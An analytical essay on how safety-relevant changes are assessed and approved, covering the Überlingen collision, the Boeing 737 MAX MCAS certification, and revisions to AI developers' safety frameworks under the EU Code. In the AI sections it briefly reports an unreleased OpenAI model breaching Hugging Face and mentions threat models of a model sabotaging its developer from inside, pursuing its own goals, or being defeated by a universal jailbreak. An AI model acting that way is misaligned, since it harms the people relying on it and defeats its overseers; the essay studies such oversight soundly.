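A risk assessment can also come too late to affect the decision. If an airline has already signed the contract, announced a launch date and trained its staff, the person writing the assessment can still add controls but can hardly recommend cancelling. The document may look just like one written in time, but an auditor can compare its date with the contract's and ask whether the airline has ever rejected or postponed a change because of an assessment.

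Approving the procedure doesn't necessarily prevent this. Under EASA's guidance for air traffic services, the authority checks that the procedure covers the whole life of a change, assigns responsibilities and makes the necessary evidence mandatory. The authority doesn't have to approve the parts about project management, which is presumably where a provider commits its money and sets its dates.

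### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154M flying from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people on board the two aircraft. Air traffic control in Zurich was responsible for both flights, and technicians were working on its systems that night. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) describes the work in detail in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

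The company that ran the Zurich centre was changing how it divided the upper airspace into sectors. This meant modifying the flight plan system and several systems connected to it, in a job due to start at 21:00 UTC and last about six hours. Ten technicians took part, five or six of them in the control room. The work and an unrelated fault left the controller with fewer aids than usual:

| Function | State before the collision at 21:35:32 |
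|---|---|
| Main radar display | In fallback mode from 21:13, and by 21:18 no longer matching new radar targets to flight plans automatically |
| Visual warning of conflicts between aircraft | Unavailable |
| Audible warning | Available; sounded at 21:35:00, but nobody in the room heard it |
| Direct phone lines to neighbouring centres | Off from 21:23 until 21:34:37 |
| Backup phone system | Faulty |

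At about 21:15 the second controller went to rest, as was customary at night. The remaining controller had to handle the two aircraft and a delayed Airbus approaching Friedrichshafen, using two workstations with different radio frequencies. He spent time trying to phone Friedrichshafen on the faulty backup system. Controllers in Karlsruhe got a warning of the conflict at 21:33:24 and tried to phone Zurich eleven times without success.

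Forty-three seconds before the collision, the Zurich controller told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Moments later, the onboard collision avoidance systems signalled the Tupolev's crew to climb and the Boeing's crew to descend. The Tupolev's crew kept following the controller, so both aircraft descended.

#### Who knew about the work

The company's two official instructions about the new sectors covered the procedures to follow once the work was finished. A separate memorandum of 25 June listed the affected systems and stated that controllers would have to work in fallback mode. It didn't explain that they would lose the visual warning, and it didn't mention the phone lines.

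Neither controller had read the documents. The BFU considered this relatively unimportant, because the controllers would not have learned from the documents how the work affected their equipment. The supervisor mentioned the work only in general terms before going home. Technicians did ask the controller for permission to switch off the phones. He refused at first, then agreed when the departing system manager asked again and assured him that the backup was available.

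The company had also assigned a manager to coordinate between controllers and technicians, and had an extra system manager on duty. The controller didn't know either manager's role, so he didn't ask them for help. Nobody had told the neighbouring centres in Munich and Karlsruhe about the work.

#### The missing risk assessment

In a safety policy published eight months earlier, the company had promised to assess changes to existing systems regularly, including engineering systems. Under the policy, its safety and risk management department should have taken part in planning the new sectors. The department didn't know about the work, so its risk manager couldn't assess it. The BFU also cites an ICAO document under which planners should analyse the risks of foreseeable technical work in advance.

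Night staffing had also changed without an assessment. The centre used to roster three controllers at night, so that two could work while one rested. The resting controller gradually took longer breaks when traffic was light. Staff shortages then reduced the roster to two, but the long breaks continued, which left one controller alone for much of the night. This resembles the problem of a change split into small parts, although there is no sign that anyone split it deliberately.

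The centre had a written procedure for letting one controller work alone during the day. After two incidents in which aircraft came too close, Swiss investigators and the Swiss regulator expressed concern about this procedure. The centre defended the decision it had already made by replying that the practice was common internationally, but it had not carried out an objective risk assessment. The discussion was still going on when the aircraft collided.

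#### What the investigators concluded

The BFU identified two immediate causes. The controller noticed the conflict too late to keep the aircraft properly apart, and the Tupolev's crew descended against the instruction of their collision avoidance system. The BFU also found systemic causes. The international rules for collision avoidance systems were incomplete and partly contradictory. The Zurich company's management had not ensured continuous staffing at night, and for years had tolerated one controller working alone.

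The BFU did not list the technical work or the missing risk assessment among the causes. It concluded that the radar in fallback mode was good enough for safe operations, and that one controller could generally have handled three aircraft. It also found that the visual warning would have appeared about two and a half minutes before the collision, leaving ample time to separate the aircraft. But it regarded this warning as an additional safety system that air traffic control must be able to do without. On this evidence, the work removed protections that could have caught the controller's mistake, and nobody had arranged replacements.

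The BFU gave the maintenance work more weight in its recommendations than in its list of causes. In July 2003, it called on the Swiss regulator to make sure the company, Skyguide, adopted a procedure for maintenance on air traffic control systems. The procedure was to state how the work would affect operations and which backups would remain, provide for reserve staff, and require that controllers be told in good time. The BFU also recommended that at least two controllers be on active duty at all times. Skyguide accepted the criticism that it had not been operating its controller training and safety management properly, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*.

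Under the 2017 rules, the technical work and the new night roster would both count as changes to the functional system, because the definition includes people and procedures as well as equipment. Skyguide would have had to notify the regulator and inform the affected neighbouring centres. It is less certain that the regulator would have reviewed the work. Engineers might have described it as a familiar overnight job, which would have given its argument a low score for unfamiliarity, and then only the separate severity threshold could have led to a review. A review would also have depended on Skyguide sending the notification, and the company's own risk manager had not heard about the work.

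## Classifying a change to an aircraft design: the Boeing 737 MAX

Almost every change to a certified aircraft design, however small, needs someone's approval, unlike many changes at an airline. The Boeing 737 MAX was a large set of changes to an older aircraft, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. By March 2019 two of the aircraft had crashed, killing all 346 people on board. In both crashes, flight-control software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) repeatedly pushed the nose down. Boeing had made MCAS more powerful while the FAA was still certifying the aircraft, and some of the officials involved in the approval didn't know about the change.

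### Minor and major changes

Under section 21.93 of the US rules (eCFR, *Changes to Type Certificates*), a minor change is one that has "no appreciable effect" on weight, balance, structural strength, reliability, operational characteristics or anything else that affects airworthiness. Every other change is major. The EU's rule 21.A.91 (EASA, *21.A.90A Scope*) uses nearly the same words but adds environmental characteristics and operational suitability data, which cover matters such as pilot training. The US rules have separate classes for changes in noise, emissions and fuel efficiency, which apply in addition to the minor or major label.

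Neither rule defines "appreciable". EASA's guidance fills the gap with conditions that make a change major, including these:

- The change requires an adjustment to the certification basis.
- The applicant wants to show compliance by a method that EASA has not previously accepted for this kind of change.
- The applicant needs a considerable amount of new evidence, or has to re-evaluate much of the old.
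- The change alters the aircraft's airworthiness or operating limitations.
- The change introduces or affects a function whose failure would be hazardous or catastrophic.

The last condition depends on what a part does, so a small change can be major. For example, an engineer might edit one number that sets how strongly a flight-control computer reacts to a sensor. The guidance lists such adjustments as major if they make the aircraft handle worse. It also usually treats changes to the most safety-critical software as major, but makes an exception for varying a parameter within a range the company has already verified.

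A company that is unsure how to classify a change should consult EASA and record the reasons for its decision. If the conditions make a change major but the company thinks that is unjustified, it can ask EASA to reclassify the change, and EASA then takes responsibility for the decision.

### Who gives the approval

In the EU, EASA can approve both minor and major changes. An approved design organisation, a company whose design work EASA has examined and oversees, can also approve them, but only within the limits recorded in its approval. When it approves a minor change, it keeps the evidence on file and shows it to EASA on request.

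For a major change that needs EASA's approval, the applicant must propose how closely EASA should check it. The applicant bases this proposal on how likely it is to have missed a failure to comply, and on how much such a failure could affect safety. Air traffic authorities use much the same two estimates to select changes for review.

Under the US rules, an applicant can get a minor change approved by any method the FAA accepts, before sending the agency any data. For a major change, the applicant must submit the data, show that the change and the areas it affects meet the requirements, and certify that it has complied with them.

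US law lets the FAA delegate certification work. Boeing holds an Organization Designation Authorization, under which some Boeing employees approve documents and make findings of compliance on the FAA's behalf. The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes how this worked for the MAX. The FAA set up the review after the crashes, with experts from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities.

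About 1,500 people worked in Boeing's delegated organisation. The FAA office that oversaw them had 45 staff, 24 of them engineers, and assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme. The FAA initially let Boeing's organisation accept about 40% of the MAX's certification plans, and handed over more as the project went on. It first kept responsibility for the safety documents related to MCAS, but later delegated that too.

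The review criticized the FAA for knowing too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate. It didn't object in principle to delegating some of this work, which most aviation authorities do.

Employees who act for the FAA also have to judge their own employer's work. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the committee's Democratic staff, cites a 2016 internal Boeing survey in which 39% of respondents in this role perceived "undue pressure".

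### Which year's standards apply

Safety standards change over the decades in which a manufacturer builds an aircraft. The changed product rule, section 21.101 in the United States and 21.A.101 in the EU, decides when a modified aircraft has to meet the current ones. As a starting point, a major change and the areas it affects must meet the standards in force when the company applies. The company can use older standards if the regulator finds one of the following:

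- The change is not significant.
- The area or system in question is not affected by the change.
- Meeting the current standard would be impractical or would not contribute materially to safety.

A change is automatically significant if the aircraft doesn't keep its general configuration or principles of construction, or if the assumptions behind its certification are no longer valid. A change can also be so extensive that the regulator would have to investigate nearly the whole design again. EASA calls this a substantial change, and the company then needs a new type certificate. Whoever classifies a design change therefore has three separate questions to answer:

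| Question | Test | What depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| Is it minor or major? | Appreciable effect on airworthiness | The route to approval |
| Is it significant? | Configuration, construction and certification assumptions | Whether older standards can apply |
| Is it substantial? | Need for a nearly complete new investigation | Whether the company needs a new type certificate |

The rule also limits what a company can gain by dividing a large change into small ones. In EASA's example, a company wants to increase an aircraft's weight by 5%, after earlier increases of 4% and 3%. It has to treat the proposal as an increase of about 12%, because it must count all changes since the standards for the affected area were last upgraded.

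The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its twelfth derivative. The MAX had to meet a mixture of standards dating from 1967 to 2012, when Boeing applied for certification, and Boeing chose to meet some later ones as well. Since 1982, newly certified airliners have commonly had a central system that displays faults and helps pilots prioritize them. The FAA accepted Boeing's argument that installing one on the MAX would be impractical and too expensive. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure suggests that such a system might have reduced the confusion on both accident flights.

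The angle-of-attack sensors, which measure the angle at which the aircraft meets the oncoming air, fell outside the process for a different reason. Boeing had carried them over from the previous generation of the 737, and none of the changes affected them, although MCAS relied on their readings. The rule covers areas that a change affects but not unchanged parts that can affect the change. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended extending certification to those parts.

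### How MCAS grew

The FAA Technical Advisory Board's *Technical Advisory Board on the Design Change to the B737 MAX* (2020) describes MCAS as part of the speed trim system, which improves how the aircraft handles in pitch (the nose moving up or down) at certain speeds and angles of attack. MCAS did this by moving the horizontal stabiliser, an adjustable surface at the tail, without the pilots commanding it.

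Boeing originally added MCAS because, without it, the aircraft might not have met the handling requirements in high-speed manoeuvres such as a steadily tightening turn. Flight tests then revealed unacceptable behaviour near a stall at low speed, so Boeing extended MCAS to deal with that too. In March 2016, the MAX programme's general manager and chief project engineer approved a redesign that let MCAS move the stabiliser further at low speed. Christopher Hart, who chaired the Joint Authorities Technical Review, described the result as "a much more aggressive system".

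The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure found several earlier points at which Boeing employees had discussed the software's risks or how to present it:

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2012 | A Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated uncommanded, and found the condition "catastrophic" |
| June 2013 | Boeing employees planned to describe MCAS as an addition to the existing speed trim system |
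| December 2015 | A Boeing employee acting for the FAA asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor |
| March 2016 | Boeing approved the redesign; within hours, it asked the FAA to approve removing MCAS from the pilots' operations manual, and the FAA agreed |

According to the minutes of the 2013 meeting, the reason for the plan was that if Boeing emphasised that MCAS was a new function, there might be "a greater certification and training impact". Boeing wanted to spare airlines the cost of simulator training for pilots who already flew the older 737. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA agreed to the plan, and the committee found no evidence that this person told the agency. It also found no evidence that any of the four Boeing employees acting for the FAA who knew about the 2012 simulator result had reported it to the agency.

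The committee couldn't establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign with the request to change the manual. Either way, the FAA approved the removal based on an earlier version of the software.

### The safety assessments

A manufacturer uses a functional hazard assessment to work out how each function could fail and how serious each failure would be. The system safety assessment then has to show that the design makes the serious failures rare enough. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing had revised some of these documents for the MAX, but had not done so consistently as MCAS changed:

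| Document or analysis | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Certification plans | Boeing did not update them to describe the low-speed extension |
| Preliminary system safety assessment | Boeing did not update it for the extension either |
| Hazard assessments for the speed trim system and flight control computer | Boeing updated the reports from the previous 737, but apparently didn't use them to look for new hazards from MCAS |
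| Safety assessment of MCAS as one complete function | Boeing did not carry one out |
| Pilots' workload after a false sensor reading, with MCAS active | Boeing did not assess it completely |

Boeing classified one kind of MCAS failure as hazardous, the level below catastrophic, so its probability could be at most 1 in 10 million. Boeing reached this figure by combining the probability of the failure with a 1 in 1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a particular part of its flight envelope (the range of speeds and manoeuvres it can fly). With that credit, a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 is low enough:

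10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁷

The review considered this a misuse of the 1 in 1,000 figure, which comes from guidance on choosing test flights. The multiplication also makes sense only if the failure is much less dangerous in the rest of the flight envelope. Both accident aircraft had problems within minutes of takeoff.

Boeing also relied on pilots to counter MCAS if it activated wrongly. Under the company's own design instructions, engineers were supposed to try to eliminate a hazard, or add protective features and warnings, before depending on the crew. MCAS took its reading from one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors and could not compare the two to detect a false reading. In its review of the aircraft's return to service, the FAA (2022) listed the use of a single sensor as the first safety issue, followed by the software's ability to issue repeated commands and its authority over the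 stabiliser.

The assumption about how quickly pilots would respond was also weak. To test how the MAX handled with its stabiliser out of position, Boeing assumed that the stabiliser would move for three seconds at 0.2 degrees per second, or 0.6 degrees in total. MCAS could move it at 0.27 degrees per second, or 0.81 degrees in the same time, about a third more. The three-second assumption dated from decades earlier, when pilots constantly watched the autopilot. The review cites a NASA study in which airline pilots took substantially longer to recognise and respond to abnormal events, even ones they expected, than assumed in the official guidance.

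The MAX as a whole was already a major change, so this part of the classification worked. But the rule also makes a change automatically significant if it invalidates the assumptions used for certification. The review found that MCAS had invalidated assumptions about how crews would respond to a false angle-of-attack reading under certain conditions. Boeing had carried those assumptions over from earlier aircraft without formally validating them. A regulator can apply this test only if someone has checked the old assumptions against the new design.

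EASA currently advises applicants that they may need to reassess a design's certification basis if the design evolves during certification. Boeing's redesign came nearly four years after its application and more than ten months before the FAA's approval. The FAA would still have had time to reassess the certification basis if its certification engineers had known they needed to.

### Which officials knew

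The US Department of Transportation's inspector general compiled a timeline of the certification (Department of Transportation OIG, 2020). According to Insurance Journal (2020), it showed that FAA flight-test staff knew MCAS's range had been increased, but that Boeing hadn't told the FAA's certification engineers about significant revisions to the system. Courthouse News reported the same. The FAA official who approved removing MCAS from the manuals told investigators that they hadn't heard about the changes either.

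The Joint Authorities Technical Review judged that the documents submitted to the FAA would not have made its technical staff aware of the MCAS software's architecture, the signals it used or the limits of its authority. The description of MCAS was scattered over several documents, many of them revised versions of documents for the previous 737. The FAA received a summary of the hazard assessment only when it authorised its own inspections and flight tests of the aircraft, too late to influence the design. Boeing kept the detailed analysis, including important assumptions, in its internal files.

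Removing MCAS from the draft manual also affected the FAA's judgement on training. The board that evaluates how much training pilots need for a new aircraft wasn't fully aware of MCAS, so it could not properly assess whether pilots should learn about it.

### The two crashes

The day before the first crash, a mechanic in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. On the next flight, the sensor gave false readings and MCAS pushed the nose down. An extra pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to use two switches that cut electrical power to the stabiliser. The captain later recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches.

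The next crew therefore lacked that information when Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea 13 minutes after take-off, killing all 189 people on board. A rescue diver also died during the recovery.

On 7 November, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual to tell crews what to do if the stabiliser moved out of control. Four months later, on 10 March 2019, the left sensor on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 began giving false readings soon after take-off from Addis Ababa. MCAS activated four times, and the aircraft crashed six minutes into the flight, killing all 157 people on board. The FAA prohibited US operation of the MAX three days later.

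The cut-off switches stop MCAS, but they also disable the electric control that pilots normally use to bring the stabiliser back. If the crew uses the switches before correcting the stabiliser's position, they have to move it by turning a wheel by hand. The Joint Authorities Technical Review warned that the force needed increases with speed and with the distance the stabiliser has moved, so a slow response can make recovery much harder.

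The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure drew its account of the flights from the Indonesian and Ethiopian accident reports. The Indonesian investigators also found that photographs in Lion Air's maintenance records, supposedly of the sensor repair on the accident aircraft, showed a different aircraft.

### Boeing's answer, and what the approval covered

Boeing and the FAA have maintained that the certification complied with the regulations, and they have considerable support. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that both had followed the applicable rules in treating the MAX as a derivative that didn't need a new type certificate. In a 2021 audit, the Department of Transportation OIG also found that they had followed the established certification process. The committee's Republican leaders took a similar position in a statement published by AJOT, but added that the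 FAA and Boeing now had to re-evaluate the assumptions behind the decisions.

Compliance was less clear on some technical points. For example, the review couldn't determine how Boeing had shown that the autopilot met the current standard, and it asked the FAA to re-examine the stall demonstrations. The Democratic staff responded to Boeing's defence by arguing that if an aircraft type that complied with the rules could crash twice in less than five months, the regulatory system itself needed repair.

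Boeing's answer addresses whether it followed the procedure, but doesn't explain why important documents described an earlier version of MCAS. The committee accepted that some failures by Boeing's delegated employees to pass on information did not break FAA rules or guidance. A company could therefore follow the process and still leave the FAA with inaccurate information about its aircraft.

The MAX needed prior approval and received it, but reviewers were working from an outdated description of the aircraft, which limited what the approval requirement could achieve. Users of an AI model may similarly rely on a published evaluation of an earlier version. The FAA's flight-test staff knew something about the redesigned MCAS, so the evidence doesn't show that the agency would have rejected it if everyone there had known. The Joint Authorities Technical Review nevertheless believed that FAA involvement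 in certifying MCAS would probably have led to a safer design.

### The 2020 Act and what had changed by 2026

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which addresses the disclosure gap that MCAS exposed. Even when the FAA has delegated certification work, it must require manufacturers of large airliners to submit safety-critical information. This includes the functions and possible failures of any system that can operate the flight controls without a command from the crew. Manufacturers must also disclose discoveries and design changes that would materially alter what they have submitted. Under that rule, Boeing would have had to report the March 2016 redesign.

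The Act also requires the FAA to set milestones during certification for checking whether a system has changed enough to count as novel. Boeing had used a version of MCAS on a military tanker, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review thought the FAA should have treated the MAX's version as novel because it differed in important ways.

The Act directs the FAA to begin revising its rules for derivative aircraft and to make sure that it evaluates changes in the context of the whole aircraft. This follows a recommendation by members of the review that regulators assume a change affects the entire aircraft until the applicant shows otherwise. They found that the existing process worked for separate changes but did not adequately address cumulative effects, interactions between systems or pilots' responses. The guidance on when a change is substantial focused on large structural changes and overlooked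 software.

The FAA had not completed this reform by August 2026. On 17 August, section 21.101 still covered only "the change and areas affected by the change" and kept the same three grounds for using older standards. It was last amended in February 2024. The surrounding rules on design changes did not repeat the Act's disclosure duty, so that duty came from the statute.

The inspector general's 2021 audit made 14 recommendations, and the FAA agreed with all of them. Two were still listed as open in 2026. One was to update the changed product rule to deal with new technology and exceptions. The other was to have the FAA group that evaluates pilot procedures and training start formally documenting its approvals.

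## Updating a safety framework under the EU Code

Boeing redesigned MCAS but didn't update important documents that described the old version. Similarly, an AI developer's models can become more capable while its company-wide Framework still describes last year's risks and safeguards. The Code specifies when signatories should re-examine the Framework and what they should record when they change it, but it doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the change.

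### When a signatory must reassess its Framework

Under Measure 1.3 of the Code, a signatory must carry out a "Framework assessment" every 12 months, counting from the day it places the model on the market. It must do one sooner if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the Framework's adequacy or the company's adherence to it, or will do so. Samwald and colleagues give three examples of such grounds:

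- The company is going to develop models in a materially different way, and can foresee that this will make the risks of at least one model unacceptable.
- A serious incident or near miss, involving one of its models or a similar one, suggests that a model's risks are unacceptable.
- A model's risks have changed materially or are likely to, for example because safeguards have become less effective or the model has developed new capabilities.

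The company may therefore have to review its safety framework before its own model causes any harm. A planned change in training methods can require a review, and so can an incident at a competitor with a similar model.

OpenAI appeared to have two such grounds in August 2026. One of its unreleased models had breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had determined that another, Astra, might have reached a critical level of cybersecurity capability. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI had changed several safety practices and was rewriting its main safety document, the Preparedness Framework.

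The assessment has two parts. In the adequacy check, the signatory considers whether its processes suit the risks of its models, given how it develops and sells them now and how it expects to over the next 12 months. In the adherence check, it lists each time it failed to follow the Framework since the last assessment, explains why, and works out what it must do to keep following it. If it finds a risk of further lapses, it must write a remediation plan.

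Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, did something similar in October 2024, before the Code existed. It reviewed how well it had followed its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) and found four shortfalls, all of which it judged to pose minimal risk. For example, one round of tests had finished three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. Anthropic dealt with three of the four at least partly by changing or clarifying the policy. It lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six because, according to the changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the shorter interval had led teams to prioritize frequent tests over thorough ones.

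That may well have been an improvement, but an outsider must see both the lapse and the new rule to judge such a fix. Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office access to the Framework and its updates but doesn't mention the assessment, so officials may have to ask for the record of lapses.

If the assessment shows that the Framework needs changing, the signatory must update it without undue delay. Every update needs a changelog explaining how and why the Framework has changed, with a version number and a date. Signatories can follow the structure of a template Framework from METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, which has separate headings for the triggers, the contents of the assessment and the changelog (METR, 2025).

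Measure 1.1 determines which information has to stay current. This includes risk tiers, safeguards, responsibilities, and the signatory's estimates of when it will have a model that exceeds the highest risk tier any of its models has reached. A signatory therefore has a reason to update its Framework if its forecast turns out to be too slow, even if no procedure has changed. It must also disclose in the Framework whether governments or other outsiders influence the decision to release a model, and by what process. A signatory could use this passage to promise to wait for the AI Office's view, but the Code doesn't require this.

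### Working out the dates

Suppose a signatory plans to release its first model with systemic risk on Monday 15 March 2027, and revises its Framework that June. If it uses all the time the Code allows, and no public holidays intervene, the dates are as follows:

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Company confirms its first Framework | 1 March 2027 |
| AI Office has access to it | 8 March 2027 |
| Company releases the model | 15 March 2027 |
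| Company confirms a revised Framework and starts using it | 7 June 2027 |
| AI Office has access to the revision | 14 June 2027 |
| Annual Framework assessment falls due | 15 March 2028 |

The AI Office has at least a week, and often longer, to read a company's first Framework before the model's release. The company must also confirm the Framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about the model. If it notified the Commission on 4 January, it would have to confirm the Framework by 1 February and give the AI Office access by 8 February, five weeks before release.

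The two-week rule is in the measure on creating a Framework, and the measure on updating one has no equivalent. In the example, the company could therefore relax a risk threshold on 7 June and release another model under the new threshold on 8 June, although it would still have to submit that model's report before the release. Officials might open the revised Framework six days later and could then ask questions or use their enforcement powers, but the company would already have acted on the change.

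The five days run from the moment the company confirms the new version, and the signatory describes in its own Framework how it decides that this has happened. Anthropic and OpenAI have rather different arrangements for changing their policies:

| | Anthropic's RSP | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes a change | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Any of several executives, or an internal safety group |
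| Who handles it | The board approves it, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | The legal department oversees the process; material changes go to two boards "for oversight" |
| When the public can read it | By the day it takes effect | Changelog within 30 days of a material update |

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is also meant to meet Californian law, counts the 12 months between assessments from the date the Code took effect, whereas the Code counts them from the model's release. A compliance officer should therefore check both dates.

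### Finding the right document

Anthropic and OpenAI had voluntary safety policies before the Code existed, and each now keeps its policy separate from the document it uses to meet legal requirements. In its statement on the Code, Anthropic wrote that the required Frameworks build on the RSP. The RSP now leaves any legal requirement that exceeds or differs from it to separate documents, one of which is the Frontier Compliance Framework (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026 as a public summary of its Framework under the Code. OpenAI (2026) says its older Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

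A revision of the RSP or the Preparedness Framework therefore counts as a Framework update under the Code only when the company's practice has changed in a way that makes the legal document out of date. This will often be the case at OpenAI, because OpenAI says its legal document and the Preparedness Framework together describe its practices, and the legal document refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of how the company decides on releases.

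Keeping two documents can preserve a protection that a company has dropped from its voluntary policy. In April 2025, OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion under the Preparedness Framework because the risk didn't fit the policy's definition of severe harm. The Code specifies harmful manipulation as a risk, so the Frontier Governance Framework includes it. But the public summary describes OpenAI's approach to this risk as exploratory and sets no tiers for it, while the other three risk categories have three tiers each.

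The revisions discussed next are all to voluntary policies, and two predate the Code. They are evidence of what developers change and how they explain the changes, but they provide little evidence of how the AI Office would respond.

### A footnote about insiders

Anthropic's RSP used to set AI Safety Levels, groups of safeguards that become stricter as models become more capable. The third level, ASL-3, includes a security standard for protecting model weights from theft. On 14 May 2025, shortly before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic amended a footnote listing attackers the standard did not have to stop. The earlier text explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new text excludes all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards the same month.

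Anthropic called this a minor revision and explained it in the changelog. The standard exists partly because a model might help many people make chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic thought they were more likely to get unrestricted access through a universal jailbreak, a technique that defeats all of a model's refusals, than through stolen weights. The few employees who could steal the weights therefore added little to the risk. The other reason for the standard was that a model might sabotage the company's work from inside, which generally doesn't depend on theft.

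Anthropic narrowed the standard just before it had to meet it, which invites the objection that it made the change because it would otherwise have missed the standard. In the changelog, Anthropic addresses whether the excluded attackers matter, but not the timing. The dates don't prove the objection, since a company may study a requirement most closely when it is about to apply it. But they do give an outsider reason to want to see the analysis behind the change and to know when Anthropic did that analysis.

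A signatory making the same edit today would also have to consider Measure 6.1 of the Code, which requires a security goal that names the attackers the company intends to stop, including insider threats. A company that excluded its most capable insiders from that goal would have to explain which insiders it still covered.

### Dropping the commitment to pause

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced the whole RSP with version 3.0. Anthropic had previously described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risks acceptable, which implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide those safeguards. Version 3.0 doesn't include this promise. It separates the measures Anthropic will take whatever its competitors do from a more demanding set that it recommends for the whole industry but won't commit to following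 alone.

Anthropic's main reason was a collective action problem. If careful developers stop while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Anthropic had also found its thresholds hard to apply. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A single company might also be unable to implement some future safeguards. The research organisation RAND describes its highest security level for model weights as "currently not possible".

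On 10 February, two weeks before it rewrote its safety framework, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 hadn't reached a threshold called AI R&D-4, roughly the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. It added that ruling this out had become harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If a model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to make an "affirmative case" explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals. The new framework, version 3.0, replaced AI R&D-4 with a much higher threshold and dropped the commitment to produce that case.

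In *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund objected that without the pause commitment, Anthropic is more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks. They also feared that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own policies. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, responded to the criticism he expected in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He wrote that Anthropic had always been able to revise the RSP and had warned that it might remove key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones.

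The earlier texts partly support him. Williams and Freund explain that the first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor being about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version also let Anthropic loosen them if any developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. But the exception was in a footnote, and Anthropic didn't correct the many people who took the promise to be binding.

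Williams and Freund ended up more favourable than they began. Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards, and they preferred an honest statement of the company's limits to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also welcomed a new roadmap of non-binding safety goals and a new Risk Report every three to six months, although Anthropic still largely judges its own progress. These documents make it easier to see what the company is doing, but they don't replace a condition that would have stopped a release.

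Anthropic has revised the policy four more times since, and twice redefined when AI has dramatically accelerated AI research. Under the current text, the pace must double, meaning that one year brings as much progress as two years would have brought otherwise. Suppose that computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each normally improve threefold in a year:

3 × 3 = 9 times in a normal year
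9 × 9 = 81 times in a year at double the pace

Doubling the normal figure would give 18, which is far too low for the threshold. In July 2026, Anthropic added that the threshold is not met if AI tools greatly speed up research but other factors hold overall progress constant or slow it.

Anthropic described the first of these redefinitions as mostly a clarification. But a model that crosses the threshold counts as "highly capable", which can require Anthropic to commission an external review and, if Anthropic has a clear lead over its competitors, to delay development. Anyone classifying an edit to a definition should check which obligations depend on that definition before accepting that the edit is only a clarification.

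### OpenAI's clause on rival developers

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the new version as a sharper focus on the most important risks, with stronger requirements for reducing them. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) also contains a clause for the case where another developer releases a highly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. If OpenAI can rigorously confirm that this has happened, it may adjust the safeguards it requires of itself in that area, on three conditions:

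- OpenAI judges that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the adjustment.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support this.

The stated reason is that the rival's release would raise the risk to the world and limit how much OpenAI's own safeguards could reduce it. The news report *OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI* (2025) linked the clause to commercial pressure to release models quickly, and noted that OpenAI had been accused of lowering its safety standards. OpenAI addresses this concern with the third condition, which it included to avoid "a race to the bottom on safety".

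That condition is weak if the rival has hardly any safeguards, because almost any safeguards would be more protective. The clause then depends mainly on the first condition, which also has a weakness. Once a dangerous system is available, several developers could relax their safeguards in turn, and each may add only a little risk. EASA deals with a similar problem in aircraft design by adding up successive weight increases. OpenAI's clause has no comparable rule for adding up the effects of several developers' decisions.

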